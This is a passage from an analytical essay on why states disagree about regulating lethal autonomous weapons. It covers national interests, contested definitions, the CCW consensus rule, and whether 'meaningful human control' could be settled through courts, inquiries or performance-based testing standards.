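But this explanation fits states' agreement about older weapons better than their disagreement about newer ones. Norway and the United States both operate modern air defenses, but Norway pressed for people to be able to act on their judgment after launch, while the United States wanted to require this only where feasible. Practice also doesn't always come before rules. Bode and Huelss point out that states banned blinding lasers before the weapons were fully operational, although they regulated submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after using them.

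A practice also has to be visible before other countries can accept or reject it. These practices usually take place where the public has no access, according to a summary of AutoNorms, a project in which Bode studied these norms, on the European Union's research database, CORDIS. In 2021, for example, a United Nations panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone the year before to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out every mission, but it had previously advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". If outsiders can't tell which mode the operators used, they don't know what precedent the attack set. Secret practice can still change what an army's own officers regard as normal, but it is hard to see how it could produce a standard that other countries share.

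### What states would have to give up

Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, gives the simplest explanation, that armies value autonomy more than the weapons they have agreed to give up. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon, and armies could partly replace land mines and cluster munitions with other weapons, but autonomy can go into almost any weapon. It lets one person operate dozens of vehicles, removes the radio link that an enemy could jam, and shortens reaction times. India also sees autonomy as a chance to catch up with richer armies. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, similarly find that states' differing interests leave little room for consensus on the central terms.

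Interests can shape definitions too. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) gives the example of Britain, which in 2017 described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The British government could then say it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood propose a neutral basic definition, to which people could add details that suit their purpose, such as whether a weapon targets people or equipment.

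This could stop people from misunderstanding each other, but Sauer doubts that definitions were the real obstacle. He thinks it was a mistake to look for a separate category of weapon instead of asking which tasks humans should keep. Later events support him. In September 2026 the GGE agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons, but its members continued to disagree about human control.

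National interest explains the behavior of the United States and Russia well, but it doesn't explain why philosophers, who have no military interests to protect, disagree just as much. The history of land mines offers evidence both for and against explaining governments' positions by national interest. Most countries accepted a ban on anti-personnel mines in the late 1990s even though armies found them useful, so governments sometimes give up weapons that work. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left the treaty because they fear Russia.

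Governments can also be wrong about their interests. Sauer argues that the great powers should want limits out of self-interest, because opposing weapons that react to each other at machine speed could turn a crisis into a war. A similar fear helped produce the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Better arguments might therefore help if they changed how governments saw their interests.

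The CCW's consensus rule makes the disagreement look more complete than it is. In November 2026, more than 100 states wanted a new law, but a few governments blocked a mandate to negotiate one. Bode and colleagues (2023) think legal norms are still possible if some states start a process outside the CCW. If the main military powers did not join, such a treaty would not bind the countries that matter most, although Kakko notes that it could still have influence and contribute to customary international law.

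### Could "meaningful" work like "reasonable"?

Twelve years of vague wording may not be a failure, because a vague standard can become clearer through use. The law requires drivers to take "reasonable care," which is vague by itself, but courts have applied the phrase to so many accidents that a lawyer can usually predict whether they would find a particular driver negligent. If "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment" developed in the same way, nobody would need to define them fully in advance.

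Crootof compares meaningful human control to two existing bans, one on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and one on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both bans are clear in extreme cases but leave room for honest disagreement in between. She expects states' legal reviews of new weapons to make the idea of human control more concrete over time.

Her own example of such a disagreement, over anti-personnel mines, is less encouraging. Campaigners argued that the mines were already unlawful because they were indiscriminate. The United States replied that this wasn't true of "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves. No court settled the question for everyone. Campaigners got a separate treaty, but the United States never joined it.

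Courts do hear cases about war, but they decide few about targeting, and they have difficulty turning an open standard into a precise one. In 2011 an international tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly over the shelling of towns. The judges had treated shells that landed more than 200 meters from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2012. They found that the trial court had not justified the 200-meter figure, but they did not replace it with another.

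Weapons reviews are more common than trials, but each state reviews its own weapons and rarely publishes the results. By contrast, a judge who decides what was reasonable hears both sides and gives reasons that other judges can criticize. Armed forces also have no established meaning to rely on because, as the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* points out, "meaningful human control" is not a recognized military term.

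Accident inquiries may be the best substitute. The reports on the Vincennes and the British Tornado publicly explained what the crews had seen and where the procedures had failed. Holland Michel's questions would suit this kind of inquiry well. But militaries choose when to hold inquiries and what to release. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

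Crootof has proposed another institution that could help, a system of "war torts" that would recognize the fault of states and compensate victims even when there is nobody to convict. Although this isn't her main reason for proposing it, the system would also let judges regularly decide how much human judgment was enough. But governments that would not accept the word "negotiate" are unlikely to agree to a system under which they could be sued.

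### Testing weapons instead

Some scholars think the amount of human control is the wrong thing to regulate. In a 2014 passage that Crootof quotes, Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman wrote that what matters is "ever greater compliance" with the core duties of the law of war.

Roff defends human control but thinks people have misunderstood it. She says it always meant the rules and processes that people create to govern weapons, never physical control over each shot. In that sense, she argues, the American phrase and "meaningful human control" mean essentially the same thing. She calls it "at best wrong-headed and at worst inhumane" to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon because a human fires the mortar.

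An alternative is a performance standard, like Simpson and Müller's "tolerance level". Armies could use any weapon that kept wrongful attacks below a set rate, whether a person or a program chose the target. This standard would be easier to test than "meaningful" human control, because testers can count mistakes. They could also see when a human crew was more dangerous than a program.

Kakko replies by imagining a person and a machine that each make the right choice 99 times out of 100. They are equally accurate, but Kakko would still want a human in or on the loop, because a machine can't be accountable for the one mistake. The example shows that a performance standard is incomplete because it leaves out accountability. But accountability may not require a person to approve or watch every strike, since an officer could accept responsibility for the known error rate before launch.

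In practice, people would still have to judge whether the test results applied. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks 1 truck in 1,000 during trials, and the enemy then starts moving ammunition in the same model of truck that a relief agency uses. The weapon is still certified, but the trial figure is no longer a good guide to how often it will attack the wrong truck. A commander has to notice this and decide whether to stop using the weapon. Someone also had to decide that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 was acceptable, and no trial can measure whether destroying a truck was worth a civilian's life.

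Performance standards would probably work best where Sauer already accepts a high degree of autonomy. His example is a frigate whose defenses may fire by themselves for short periods, only at incoming missiles and only in open water. But he thinks a person who understands the situation should fire every shell from a tank in a city. Armies could require both performance standards and human judgment for the same weapon, just as aviation regulators set strict performance standards for airliners and still require a captain, who may break the normal rules in an emergency.
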